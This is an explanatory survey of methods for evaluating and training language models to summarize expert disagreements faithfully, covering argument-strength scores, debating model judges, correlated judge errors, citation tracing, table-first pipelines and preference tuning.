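A summary can report every pair it includes correctly and still drop most of the arguments against a proposal. The strength scores that Cunningham and colleagues gave to provisions in European Parliament debates, based on maps of the arguments, measure this. In the simplest case, where no argument responds to another, every argument has a strength of 0.2. The combined strength of several arguments on the same side is:

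combined strength = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…

If *S* is the combined strength of the supporting arguments and *A* that of the attacking ones, then:

strength of the provision = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*S* − *A*)

Suppose a debate on a sugar tax contains one argument for the tax and two against. *S* is 0.2 and *A* is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so the strength is 0.42, which indicates slight opposition. If the summary leaves out both opposing arguments, the strength rises to 0.60. The remaining sentences may all be accurate, in which case an entailment checker would find no errors.

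The researchers compared the two kinds of score on summaries of two debates by Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku.

| | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Debate 1: entailment score | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Debate 1: provisions within 0.1 of their original strength | 52% | 30% |
| Debate 2: entailment score | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Debate 2: provisions within 0.1 of their original strength | 40% | 0% |

In the first debate, the summary that distorted the balance more got the higher entailment score. In the second, the two summaries scored almost the same, although Haiku's did not preserve the strength of any of the provisions.

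Argument scores also have weaknesses. Three experts on EU politics labelled a set of argument pairs as support, attack or neither, and agreed on only 76.6% of the labels, so the maps are partly a matter of opinion. Another of the study's measures is based on whether a provision withstands the arguments against it. No provision did in either the debates or the summaries, so every summary got a perfect score. The strength scores also don't depend on who made each argument, so a summary that swapped Adeyemi's name with Duarte's would get the same score. This method can therefore only supplement pair scoring.

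### Judges that argue with each other

A language model can also act as the judge, and a fluent summary can mislead it. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* reports that models often find real errors once someone tells them that a summary is unfaithful, even if they had missed those errors before. The paper's system, called MADISSE, makes use of this:

1. Four copies of a model receive the source and the summary. Two start from the view that the summary is faithful, and two from the view that it is not.
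2. They exchange arguments for up to three rounds and can change their minds.
3. If they still disagree, further copies of the model read the arguments and vote.

The table shows balanced accuracy for Llama 3 70B on summaries of meetings, interviews and news. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Meetings | Interviews | News (CNN) | News (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 68% | 56% | 60% | 68% |
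| Debate without assigned views | 69% | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Debate with assigned views | 75% | 67% | 67% | 75% |

Most of the improvement came from assigning views to the debaters. Running three separate debates and combining their votes raised the score on meetings to 78%, but that can take 36 arguments for one summary. The debates caught more errors than a single judge but also produced more false alarms.

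Judges sometimes disagree because a summary is ambiguous. One summary reported a remark by Angela Merkel "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that Merkel was responding to his comments on climate change and to Brexit itself. The source supports only the second reading, so a judge who takes the first would count the sentence as a misattribution.

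Linguists found such ambiguity in 131 of 770 sentences (17%) from meeting summaries. When the researchers removed these sentences from the test, automatic judges agreed more closely with human ones. Llama 3 identified the ambiguous sentences with a balanced accuracy of 71% when given the arguments from a debate, and 59% when given only a list of types of ambiguity. Graders of expert disputes could also use "ambiguous" as a third category. Marking "Brandt is sceptical" as ambiguous would show the writer that the sentence needs to say what Brandt is sceptical about, which a forced yes or no would not.

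### When every judge makes the same mistake

Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested this with three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They took true claims from a fact-checking dataset and changed a number in 300 of them and a name in another 300. The judges first had to decide, without any source text, whether each claim was true.

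All three judges accepted 19.3% of the claims with a wrong number and 3% of those with a wrong name, or nine claims. If the judges' errors had been independent, they would have all accepted fewer than one claim with a wrong name. One of the nine gave Steve Jobs Bill Gates's date of birth, and another gave Elton John an award that went to Bruce Springsteen. The false versions sound as plausible as the true ones, and models trained on similar texts may be misled by the same associations.

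Systems that ask for a human check only when judges disagree would miss any false claim that all the judges accept. Larger judges did not solve this problem, since three larger models unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small ones.

When the small judges received a reference text with the correct name or number, they never unanimously accepted a changed claim. The changes were easy to spot because the claim and the reference differed in a single detail. The scientific claims required the judges to interpret an abstract. The small panel no longer accepted any false scientific claim unanimously, but individual judges still accepted 2% to 6% of them.

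A reference can also distract judges from other errors. Zhou and Lin wrote 300 claims that contradicted themselves. A majority of the judges accepted 4 of these claims without a reference and 42 with one.

These were claims about facts, but the problem should be at least as serious for claims about who believes what. A judge without the transcript can only assess whether a view sounds like Duarte's, so it would easily accept a typical view in place of the real one. The judge therefore needs the transcript, though the DIAL-SUMMER results show that judges still miss swapped speakers even with it.

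### Tracing a sentence to its source

A human reader can check a summary faster when each sentence links to the passage it came from. A program that adds these links can choose the wrong passage, which can make a correct attribution look false or a false one look supported.

B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, compared two ways to find the source passage that supports each summary sentence. One used an entailment checker, and the other turned each sentence into a vector and picked the source sentences with the most similar vectors. On summaries written by people, analysts judged that the similarity method found better support overall. But when each method picked one passage per sentence, analysts marked the passage as contradicting the summary in 10% of their judgments on the similarity method, and in none on the entailment checker.

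The researchers then used similarity to trace each sentence of GPT-3.5's summaries to three source sentences. Annotators reported a contradiction in 9% to 14% of their judgments. When GPT-3.5 only paraphrased sentences that another program had extracted, the range was 6% to 9%. Each figure comes from 90 judgments, so the 13.3% and 5.6% for news articles represent 12 and 5 judgments. The annotators also disagreed widely. On one dataset, one reported 11 contradictions, another 4 and the third none.

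Most of the contradictions were not errors in the summary, often because the linked sentence described an earlier or later situation, or a related topic. The real errors included a summary that changed "likely" to "highly likely" and another that called one of four alleged masterminds of an attack "the" mastermind.

Linking sentences to source passages by similarity seems especially risky for disagreements, because opponents use the same words. "The tax reduces obesity" and "the tax does not reduce obesity" are worded almost identically, so a sentence about Adeyemi's view could link to Duarte's denial. If Adeyemi has changed her mind, the link could lead to her old view. A useful link should show the speaker and the date as well as the passage.

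B and colleagues also tested SummaC, which combines entailment scores for pairs of sentences into one score for a summary. It consistently gave higher scores to summaries made of copied sentences than to those that paraphrased. A summary of a transcript has to rephrase "I doubt it" as "Chen doubts it", so a low SummaC score could result from this rephrasing rather than from an attribution error.

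### How many checks are enough

A high accuracy per attribution can still leave errors in many summaries. If each attribution is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a summary with *n* attributions is free of errors with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten attributions:

| Accuracy per attribution | Summaries with all ten correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
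| 99.5% | 95% |

Errors are often not independent, because swapping two names creates two errors at once. If all errors came in such pairs, a summary with ten attributions would have only five independent chances of error, and at 95% accuracy about 77% of summaries would be free of errors (0.95⁵). The total number of errors would be the same as if they were independent, but fewer summaries would contain them.

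A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the true error rate. Suppose someone checks 300 randomly chosen attributions and all are correct. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The checker can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any sample without errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so 100 checks give a limit of about 3%.

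If the sample contains errors, a confidence interval shows how far the true error rate could plausibly be from the observed rate. Three errors in 300 checks give an observed rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 2.9% by Wilson's method, which Zhou and Lin also use.

The 300 attributions should each come from a different summary. If they come from 30 summaries with ten attributions each, and errors cluster within summaries, the sample contains less information than 300 independent attributions would. Counting summaries instead of attributions is safer, and finding no errors in 30 summaries shows only that fewer than about 10% of summaries contain an error.

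When a program does the checking, its own errors affect the count. Let *s* be the share of wrong attributions that it flags, *f* the share of correct ones that it flags by mistake, and *r* the share of all attributions that it flags. Then:

true error rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a program catches 80% of errors, wrongly flags 10% of correct attributions, and flags 17% of a sample. The estimated error rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. To find the program's 80% and 10% rates, people have to check some of the same attributions by hand, ideally from the same kind of debate as the sample, because a program that works well on chats between two people may not work as well on a panel of four.

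To count omissions as well, people need a second sample, drawn from the positions in the transcripts.

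## Writing the summary in steps

A model that summarizes a debate in a single prompt has to work out who holds what, decide what to keep and write the prose all at once. Some systems instead record each holder's position in a table first, working only from that holder's words, and then write the summary from the table. While the model fills in Duarte's row, Chen's words are not in the prompt, so it is less likely to confuse the two. A person can also check the table before the model writes the summary. The two-level method in the European Parliament study works similarly, and it made coverage of speakers more even, which an instruction to give them equal attention had failed to do.

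### A panel of documents

*MODS* applies this idea to questions like "Is law school worth it?", using about ten web documents for each. The system imitates a panel discussion, in which one copy of GPT-4 answers for each document and another acts as moderator:

1. **Agenda.** A search program finds the three paragraphs in each document that best match the question. From these extracts, the model plans two to five topics, such as jobs for law graduates.
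2. **Choice of documents.** The program repeats the search for each topic, and the moderator picks the documents that are relevant to it.
3. **Tailored questions.** The moderator writes a separate question for each chosen document. In a debate about electric cars, one document got a question about why General Motors had used lead-acid batteries.
4. **Outline.** The model answers each question from the three best-matching paragraphs of that document alone. It lists facts that favour "yes" and facts that favour "no", and stores them with the topic, the question and the document's number.
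5. **Final draft.** The model turns the outline into one paragraph of three sentences per topic, citing document numbers after each sentence.

The researchers tested the system on 290 sets of documents from ConflictingQA, a collection of controversial web searches, and 183 sets they gathered from Debatepedia, a wiki about debates. They compared it with eight other methods. One put all the documents into a single prompt, and two used only the best-matching paragraphs. Two grouped the material by topic first, one summarized each document and merged the results, and two revised a draft as they went through the documents.

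Coverage was the share of documents that a summary cited. To measure balance, the researchers used each document's known answer to the question. If *p* is the share of cited documents that answer yes, then:

imbalance = *p* ln(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) ln(2(1 − *p*))

The first measure is 0 if the cited documents are evenly split, 0.13 if they are split three to one and 0.69 if they are all on the same side. The second measure compared the citations with the split among the supplied documents instead of an even split. The table shows results for three-topic summaries of the ConflictingQA sets.

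| Method | Documents cited in the whole summary | Documents cited per paragraph | Imbalance per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 52% | 26% | 0.38 |
| Summarize each document, then merge | 82% | 37% | 0.31 |
| Revise a draft, topic by topic | 56% | 42% | 0.28 |
| *MODS* | 90% | 61% | 0.17 |

The paper's headline gains, 38% for coverage and 48% and 59% for the two measures of balance, are average improvements over the next-best method on single paragraphs. For whole summaries, the system had a much smaller lead over summarizing each document and merging the results. Its coverage was 90%, compared with 82%, and the two methods' summaries were about equally balanced. Much of the benefit seems to come from handling documents separately. When the researchers put all the extracts into one prompt, the outline covered 47% of the documents under each topic, down from 79%.

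Seventy-six people also rated some of the summaries from 1 to 5 for readability and balance. The system's whole summaries scored 4.04 for balance on ConflictingQA, compared with 3.94 for merged summaries and 3.54 for the single prompt. On the Debatepedia questions, the balance scores were 4.03, 3.70 and 3.55. Another method scored higher than the system for readability on both collections. The raters didn't judge whether the summaries reported the documents correctly.

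A three-topic summary on ConflictingQA required 37 model calls, took 150 seconds and cost $0.45, while summarizing and merging required 13 calls, took 69 seconds and cost $0.39. Getting an answer from every document on every topic, instead of having a moderator choose among them, raised coverage per paragraph from 61% to 75%. With five topics, this raised the cost from $0.71 to $0.83. For a panel of four experts, it makes sense to ask about all four on every topic.

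### What a citation count misses

These scores depend on which documents a summary cites, not on what the sentence before each citation says. If a summary swapped Adeyemi's and Duarte's views, it would still cite one document from each side and get full marks. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to check whether the cited documents supported the sentences, and it accepted about 98% to 99% of the system's citations. But it agreed with human judgments on only 87% of 200 test sentences, so it isn't accurate enough to confirm an error rate of 1% to 2%.

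A supported sentence can also leave out who holds the view. One sample summary, on EU expansion, begins with economic gains that a 1997 study by the Centre for Economic Policy Research predicted. The third paragraph repeats the figures and citation but drops the centre's name. Another sample, on whether audiobooks count as reading, never names who holds the views it describes.

Several citations may share one source. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had all passed its check for correct answers. In 33.2% of them, several cited web pages traced back to the same origin. Three news sites that repeat one interview with Brandt should share a row in the table.

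The outline in *MODS* also contains errors. For ten sets of documents, the researchers compared the outline's yes and no labels with labels people gave the underlying paragraphs, and about 80% matched. A program guessed which paragraph each fact came from, so some mismatches may come from wrong guesses. Still, if each of four experts' labels had an independent 80% chance of being right, all four would be right only 41% of the time.

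Some positions also don't fit a yes-or-no label. The outline could split Brandt's position between the two headings, and Chen's doesn't fit under either. A more recent system for automated journalism, *AutoJourn* (2026), still uses two sides. It writes a summary for those who agree and another for those who disagree, then merges them into a neutral version that GPT-4o can expand into a news article.

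*MODS* also assumes that both answers are equally valid, which is meant to rule out questions like whether the earth is flat. If nine documents were on one side and one on the other, the first measure of balance would give a perfect score to a summary that cited one from each side. That would be false balance if the question were settled in favor of the nine.

The GPT-4 version in the tests dates from November 2023, and newer models may need less help. In their study of film reviews, Aghaebe and colleagues recorded each critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing. They then used a fixed rule to find the overall description that differed least from the critics' verdicts, and had a model put it into words. GPT-4.1 graded how well the summaries showed disagreements between critics. Compared with combining the reviews in a prompt, the method raised the score of a small Llama model from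 1.2 to 6.4 out of 10 but lowered GPT-5's from 6.7 to 5.1.

That fixed rule would be a poor choice for an expert dispute because its output no longer shows who held which view. If the rule adds up the disagreements, the result for each aspect is the majority's verdict, and an even split becomes "mixed". The model should receive the separate rows instead.

### Starting from quotations

A row is easier to check if it contains the holder's own words. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which the model starts by copying relevant passages from the sources. A program looks for each passage in the original text and drops any it can't find. The model then groups the passages that belong in the same sentence and writes one sentence from each group. The passages it used become that sentence's citation.

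With access to the original works, such a program could have caught the invented quotations in Rosenbaum's book. But dropping a passage can also remove a position from the summary, so the program should report each failed match to the user.

Slobodkin and colleagues compared a version of this method with a model that cited whole documents as it wrote. Annotators checked both kinds of output.

| Task and method | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Time to check |
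|---|---|---|
| Summaries, whole documents cited | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summaries, passages selected first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Answers to questions, whole documents cited | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answers to questions, passages selected first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

Selecting passages first cut checking time by roughly half, but in summaries it left more sentences without full support. About 42% of those sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often next to the selected passage. The model's input still included the surrounding text, and the model sometimes used it. In a transcript, the adjacent text may be another speaker's words, so the input for the writing step should include only the selected passages.

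The method also needs several model calls, and a mistake in the selection can affect every later step. *LAQuer* (2025), a study of tracing chosen parts of a text back to its sources, notes a similar trade-off. Selecting passages first means later tracing takes much less computation, but the first draft uses more tokens.

Very short quotations can make citations worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, divided documents into pieces of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models cite the pieces that supported each statement. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. The best size was usually four to eight sentences. Citation quality at the best size was 2% to 97% higher than with single sentences, with a median of 40%. In one failure, the model cited a sentence naming Alberic III but not the sentences explaining how he was related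 to someone else.

The models in that study cited sources as they wrote, so selecting quotations first might give different results. But the problem also occurs in transcripts, where readers can't tell what "I don't accept that" rejects without the previous turn. A row should therefore contain the speaker's whole turn, or at least enough of it to show what "that" refers to.

### A verdict for each source

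Some systems record a judgment about each source instead of a quotation. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, check claims against Wikipedia, Google and PubMed, a database of medical research. Their system works as follows:

1. It writes a negated version of the claim and searches each source for both versions.
2. It keeps the best-matching sentences from each source and removes duplicates.
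3. A model gives a separate verdict for each source, with a measure of its confidence.
4. The model gives a final verdict based on the combined evidence.

The separate verdicts can show, for example, that Google's results support a claim and Wikipedia's don't. Combining the evidence hides this disagreement and doesn't always improve accuracy. With Llama 3.1 405B, the combined evidence raised accuracy on one set of disputed claims from 44% with Google alone to 57%. On a set of political claims, it lowered accuracy from 42% to 32%.

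To report an expert dispute, such a system would need a separate verdict for each person, since Google's results come from thousands of authors. It would also need to record how certain each expert is, because the confidence score measures only the model's confidence in its own verdict. The negated claims also need checking. In one of the paper's examples, the claim that a lack of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine became the claim that a surplus decreases it. Both can be true, so a search for the second may not find anyone who denies the first.

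In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four models to give a verdict and a key fact for each relevant document, then name the type of conflict, and only then answer or decline. The possible verdicts were "supports", "partially supports" and "irrelevant". Without an "opposes" verdict, only the key fact could show that Duarte denies the claim. Before training, the models scored at most 0.43 out of 1 on declining when the documents couldn't support an answer, even with detailed instructions. After training, they scored at least 0.83. The models were fairly small, but the result suggests testing whether a model can fill in such a table before relying on it.

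A system can also let the judgments influence each other. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), each copy of a model first answers from its own document. Another copy combines the answers, and the others can then revise theirs over several rounds. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, the system kept 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name, and rejected 1998, which came from a document with false information.

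Rejecting a wrong date is useful, but a summary of an expert dispute should keep a view even if the other experts reject it. The first round of answers could supply the rows of a table, but further rounds risk the same losses as other discussions between agents.

### One pass through the sugar-tax debate

For the invented debate, a program first collects each expert's turns and labels each turn with the speaker's name. The model then fills in a table with a row for each expert and a column for each question that came up. It completes one row at a time, copying the expert's words before interpreting them, and writes "not stated" if the expert didn't answer a question.

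| Holder | Words from the transcript | Does the tax cut purchases of sugary drinks? | Does it reduce obesity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | "Obesity falls substantially once the tax is in place." | Not stated | Yes, substantially |
| Brandt | "People buy fewer sugary drinks. Nobody has shown that the tax reduces obesity." | Yes | Nobody has shown it |
| Chen | "The evidence on obesity is too weak to tell." | Not stated | Too weak to tell |
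| Duarte | "The tax does not reduce obesity." | Not stated | No |

Next, the model writes a draft from the table alone. Suppose it produces this:

> Adeyemi believes that a sugar tax substantially reduces obesity, and Duarte believes that it does not. Brandt and Chen think the evidence is too weak to tell. All four accept that the tax cuts purchases of sugary drinks.

The final check splits the draft into one claim per name and compares each with its cell. "All four" counts as four names.

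| Name | Claim in the draft | Cell in the table | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | Substantially reduces obesity | Yes, substantially | Keep |
| Duarte | Does not reduce obesity | No | Keep |
| Brandt | Evidence too weak to tell | Nobody has shown it | Reword |
| Chen | Evidence too weak to tell | Too weak to tell | Keep |
| Brandt | Cuts purchases | Yes | Keep |
| Adeyemi, Chen and Duarte | Cuts purchases | Not stated | Delete |

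Only four of the eight attributions are correct as written. The model deletes the last sentence and gives Brandt a separate one: "Brandt holds that the tax cuts purchases of sugary drinks, but says nobody has shown that it reduces obesity." The model then goes through the five table cells that contain an answer and checks that each one appears in the summary.

This takes six model calls before any revision: four for the rows, one for the draft and one for the check. With *n* speakers it takes *n* + 2, so a parliamentary debate with 25 speakers would need 27.

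### Errors that the table prevents or passes on

The table helps most with errors that arise during drafting. If the draft swaps Chen's and Duarte's names, checking it against the table will turn up two claims that don't match their cells. Separate rows make it easier to see when the draft has merged two people's positions, and the "not stated" cells show where it has invented agreement among the speakers. To catch unattributed assertions, the check also has to flag any sentence about the question that doesn't say whose view it is.

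Mistakes made while filling in the table are harder to catch. If the recording software attributed Chen's turn to Duarte, the quotation, the row and the draft would all match but be wrong. The same would happen if Duarte restated Adeyemi's view to mock it and the model copied only the restatement.

Let *r* be the share of cells that are correct and *d* the share of claims in the draft that match their cells. If the two kinds of error are independent and never cancel out, then:

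share of correct attributions = *r* × *d*

With both at 95%, about 90% of attributions are correct. A perfect final check would raise *d* to 100%, but only 95% of attributions would then be correct. Writing several drafts and choosing the best (reranking) has the same limit if every draft uses the same table.

The table also can't include anyone whose words the system never received, and its four equal rows don't show how much of the field holds each position. Curated literature can add missing positions, but evidence of how widely each is held still has to come from a survey or a review.

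A person with time for only one check should compare the table with the transcript, because the final check can't correct a wrong row. They should read the turns before and after each quotation and search the transcript for relevant remarks that the table leaves out.

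## Training models to represent disagreement

Most people paste in a transcript and ask once for a summary, without filling in a table first, so they rely on whatever the model learned in training. Developers could help these users by training models to handle disagreements better. But training mainly improves whatever is rewarded, and researchers have so far rewarded coverage of arguments, balance between groups and finding the right source. None of the methods below rewards a model for attributing each position to the person who holds it.

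### How preference tuning works

A new model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to give good answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request. One is marked as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), computes a margin for each pair:

*m* = β × [ln(*c*/*c*₀) − ln(*r*/*r*₀)]

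loss = −ln(1/(1 + e^(−*m*)))

Here *c* is the probability that the model now gives the chosen answer, *c*₀ is the probability before tuning, and *r* and *r*₀ are the corresponding probabilities for the rejected answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. At the start, *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one, *m* rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

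The pairs show the model which summary is better but not why. If the chosen summary names Duarte correctly and is also longer, the model may learn to name people, to write more, or both.

Some kinds of preference training may make models worse at representing disagreement. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark for representing several viewpoints, reviews studies in which training on human feedback made models' opinions more uniform and closer to the majority's. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) cites work showing that models under-represent the rarer views in their training data. These effects matter most when a model answers from memory, since a model that always gives the same opinion of its own could still report four different ones from a transcript.

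### Rewarding coverage and faithfulness

Ri and colleagues used preference tuning to improve summaries of political opinion articles. For each topic, a model received about five short texts from each side and had to summarize one side's case. If a summary includes *g* of that side's *K* key points and *b* unsupported points, its coverage is again *g*/*K* and its faithfulness is *g*/(*g* + *b*).

To train on these qualities, the researchers needed a program that could measure them. They first built a test with known answers. Five graduate students highlighted the main arguments in 50 sets of texts, and a model rewrote each argument as a short key point. The researchers then combined true key points with false ones, which either came from the other side or reversed a true point. In one example, the articles called Florida Governor Ron DeSantis's plan for an election police force a threat to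 democracy, but the flawed summary said they praised it for protecting elections. The resulting 370 summaries had known values of *g* and *b*.

The table shows how closely each automatic measure's scores correlated with the correct ones, and how often the measure picked the better of two summaries of the same texts. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Quality | Measure | Correlation | Better summary picked |
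|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Model judge | 0.707 | 74% |
| Coverage | BERTScore | 0.527 | 82% |
| Coverage | ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences | 0.473 | 78% |
| Coverage | BLEURT, a trained similarity score | 0.086 | 53% |
| Faithfulness | Model judge | 0.706 | 54% |
| Faithfulness | AlignScore, trained to check support by a source | 0.650 | 77% |
| Faithfulness | MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model | 0.578 | 75% |
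| Faithfulness | SummaC | −0.016 | 32% |

SummaC, which also favours copied sentences, was useless here. The model judge had the highest correlation for faithfulness but performed close to chance when choosing between two summaries of the same texts. Ties may partly explain the weak result, because the judge scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5. AlignScore did well on both tests, and the researchers used it to evaluate the finished summaries.

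For training, however, they used a model judge, in a loop with four steps:

1. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), writes several summaries of one side's texts.
2. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, scores each summary for coverage and faithfulness.
3. Higher-scoring summaries become the chosen answers, and lower-scoring ones the rejected answers.
4. DPO trains Llama on these pairs, and the loop starts again.

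The researchers compared this with reranking alone, in which an untrained Llama writes nine summaries and Qwen picks the best. Four political science students then matched the key points in the texts with those in the summaries. The last three columns of the table are averages per summary.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness | Points included | Points omitted | Unsupported points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
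| Plain prompt | 0.347 | 0.642 | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.76 |
| Reranking | 0.410 | 0.673 | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Reranking and tuning | 0.437 | 0.724 | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

More elaborate prompting helped little. Having three copies of the model debate, or having one model criticize and revise its own summary, raised coverage slightly but left faithfulness about the same. In automatic tests, adding more copies or more rounds of revision also improved coverage but not faithfulness.

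Even the tuned model omitted more than half of the key points, partly because each summary was a single sentence of about 43 words. Reranking raised the faithfulness score, *g*/(*g* + *b*), mostly by adding true points (*g*), and barely reduced the number of unsupported points (*b*). Tuning reduced unsupported points from 0.74 to 0.62, but the counts varied so much between summaries that this difference could be due to chance.

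Qwen's scores may explain the pattern. On the 370 test summaries, its faithfulness scores correlated more strongly with the correct coverage scores (0.70) than with the correct faithfulness scores (0.62). Qwen's prompt for scoring faithfulness also included an instruction to check for omitted arguments. The model being trained therefore got much of its faithfulness reward by covering more.

Llama 3.1 8B is also an old model. Newer models may make fewer such errors before tuning, which would leave less for tuning to improve.

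### From a few authors to "the Left"

The prompt told the model to begin each summary with "The Left" or "The Right", so the summaries attributed the views of a few opinion writers to a whole political camp. Neither score penalizes this. "Economists believe that a sugar tax substantially reduces obesity" gets the same marks as "Adeyemi believes that a sugar tax substantially reduces obesity" because both contain the same key point. In a one-sentence summary, names also take up space that another key point could fill, so the reward favours leaving them out.

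One of the tuned model's sample summaries leaves out a disagreement about whether Joe Biden should lead the Democratic Party. In the source texts, which discuss his falling popularity, one writer wanted Biden to step forward and give voters reasons for hope, while another wanted to "dump Biden". According to the summary, the Left thought Biden's slow response to the Supreme Court's abortion ruling had hurt his image and could cost Democrats votes. Ri and colleagues count the summary as including all three highlighted key points, but it mentions neither proposal.

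Another summary by the tuned model mentions "Senator Romney's decision not to convict Donald Trump", but Romney voted to convict in both of Trump's impeachment trials. A summary of the same texts produced with a plain prompt had correctly attributed the failure to convict to Republicans in general, so the tuned model seems to have attributed his colleagues' decision to Romney.

A view attributed to a camp is also harder to check than one attributed to a named author, because a camp has no writings of its own to look up. Given the same texts on student debt relief, the plain prompt produced a summary in which the Right considers Biden's plan a "Band-Aid solution", while the debating models produced one in which the Right considers it "a reasonable measure". If the summaries had named the writers, a reader could look up what each of them wrote.

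A reward for correct attribution might not need a better judge. The researchers made false key points by reversing true ones, and a similar method could work with names. A program could take a correct summary and swap Adeyemi and Duarte, replace "Adeyemi" with "economists", or delete "Adeyemi holds that". Training would use the original as the chosen summary and the altered copy as the rejected one. Since the two would differ only in who is said to hold the view, the model couldn't earn the reward by covering more arguments. It might still learn to avoid only these artificial errors, so a test would have to use mistakes that models make on real transcripts.

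### Fairness between groups

Preference tuning can also make summaries cover different groups more evenly. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) introduced a method called FairPO in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* and tested it on product reviews and political tweets. FairPO uses Li and colleagues' earlier equal coverage measure, which compares how likely a summary's sentences are to cover documents from each group.

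FairPO creates its training pairs by changing what the model reads:

1. The model summarizes a set of documents, and an entailment checker estimates which group the summary covers most and which it covers least.
2. A program removes a tenth of the documents at random from the best-covered group, and the model writes a second summary. The program then does the same with the worst-covered group to get a third.
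3. The most even of the three summaries becomes the chosen one, and the least even becomes the rejected one.

A model can also lean towards one group across all its summaries. To correct this, FairPO gives more weight to a chosen summary that favours a group the model usually neglects. For each group, the weight is:

*w* = 2/(1 + (*O*/*U*)^(*C*/τ))

Here *O* and *U* measure how strongly recent summaries over-represented and under-represented the group, *C* is how much this summary favours it, and τ is a constant. Suppose recent summaries have mostly under-represented negative reviews, so that *U* is twice *O*. A summary that favours these reviews, with *C*/τ equal to 1, gets a weight of 1.33, while one that under-represents them to the same degree gets 0.67. FairPO then averages the weights for all groups.

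In the table, lower numbers are fairer, and each pair of numbers gives the result before and after tuning.

| Model | Unevenness within summaries | Lean across all summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 → 4.53 | 1.30 → 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 → 4.04 | 1.57 → 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 → 4.15 | 1.35 → 0.46 |

The lean across all summaries fell by about 62% to 73%, but the unevenness within summaries fell by only 12% to 21%. A model that favours a tax's supporters in one summary and its opponents in the next has no overall lean, but someone who reads only one of those summaries still gets a slanted account.

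Prompting for fairness also reduced the lean, but a small language model used as a judge rated the resulting summaries less factual than the originals, especially Gemma's. Tuning with FairPO did not lower summary quality. In a human test on product reviews, people considered FairPO's summary fairer in 18 of 30 pairs and ordinary DPO's fairer in 9. This test is the only check that doesn't depend on automatic measures, and it doesn't compare the tuned models with the untuned ones.

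FairPO checks which group a summary covers, but not whom it names or what it claims about agreement. For example, a summary of handbag reviews in the instructions for human raters said that "most agree it's a good value for its price". The favourable reviews mainly praised the bag's looks and space, and the summary seems to have turned a remark about a good price into a majority view. The raters had instructions to ignore factual accuracy when judging fairness.

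### Rewards for viewpoints, support and citations

Reinforcement learning is a more general training method in which a model tries different answers and learns from the reward each one earns. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used it to train models to present a range of human perspectives without being prompted to. The trained models, including an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, outperformed larger models that were only prompted, and gave shorter answers. The evaluation, which relied partly on a model judge, measured how well answers covered different perspectives. It didn't check who holds them, so an answer could include a view like Chen's without attributing it to anyone.

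Another approach rewards faithfulness to the source. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Roit and colleagues that uses an entailment model's output as the reward. This should discourage invented claims, but if the entailment model doesn't check who made each claim, the trained model could drop Duarte's name without losing any reward. It could also leave out difficult positions, unless another part of the reward measures coverage.

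Rewards for citations come closer to checking the holder, because they require the model to identify a particular source. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B to find the paper that a passage from another paper cites. The model makes eight attempts at each passage, and each attempt is scored only on whether it finds the paper that the original author cited. The training method compares each attempt with the others:

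advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the reward is 1 for the right paper and 0 for a wrong one, and two of the eight attempts are right, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that passage.

The model can choose only papers it has retrieved that appear in the Semantic Scholar database, so it can't earn a reward by inventing a reference. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the passage describes the paper correctly. If an author cites Duarte's paper as evidence that sugar taxes work, but Duarte argues the opposite, the model still gets the full reward for finding the paper.

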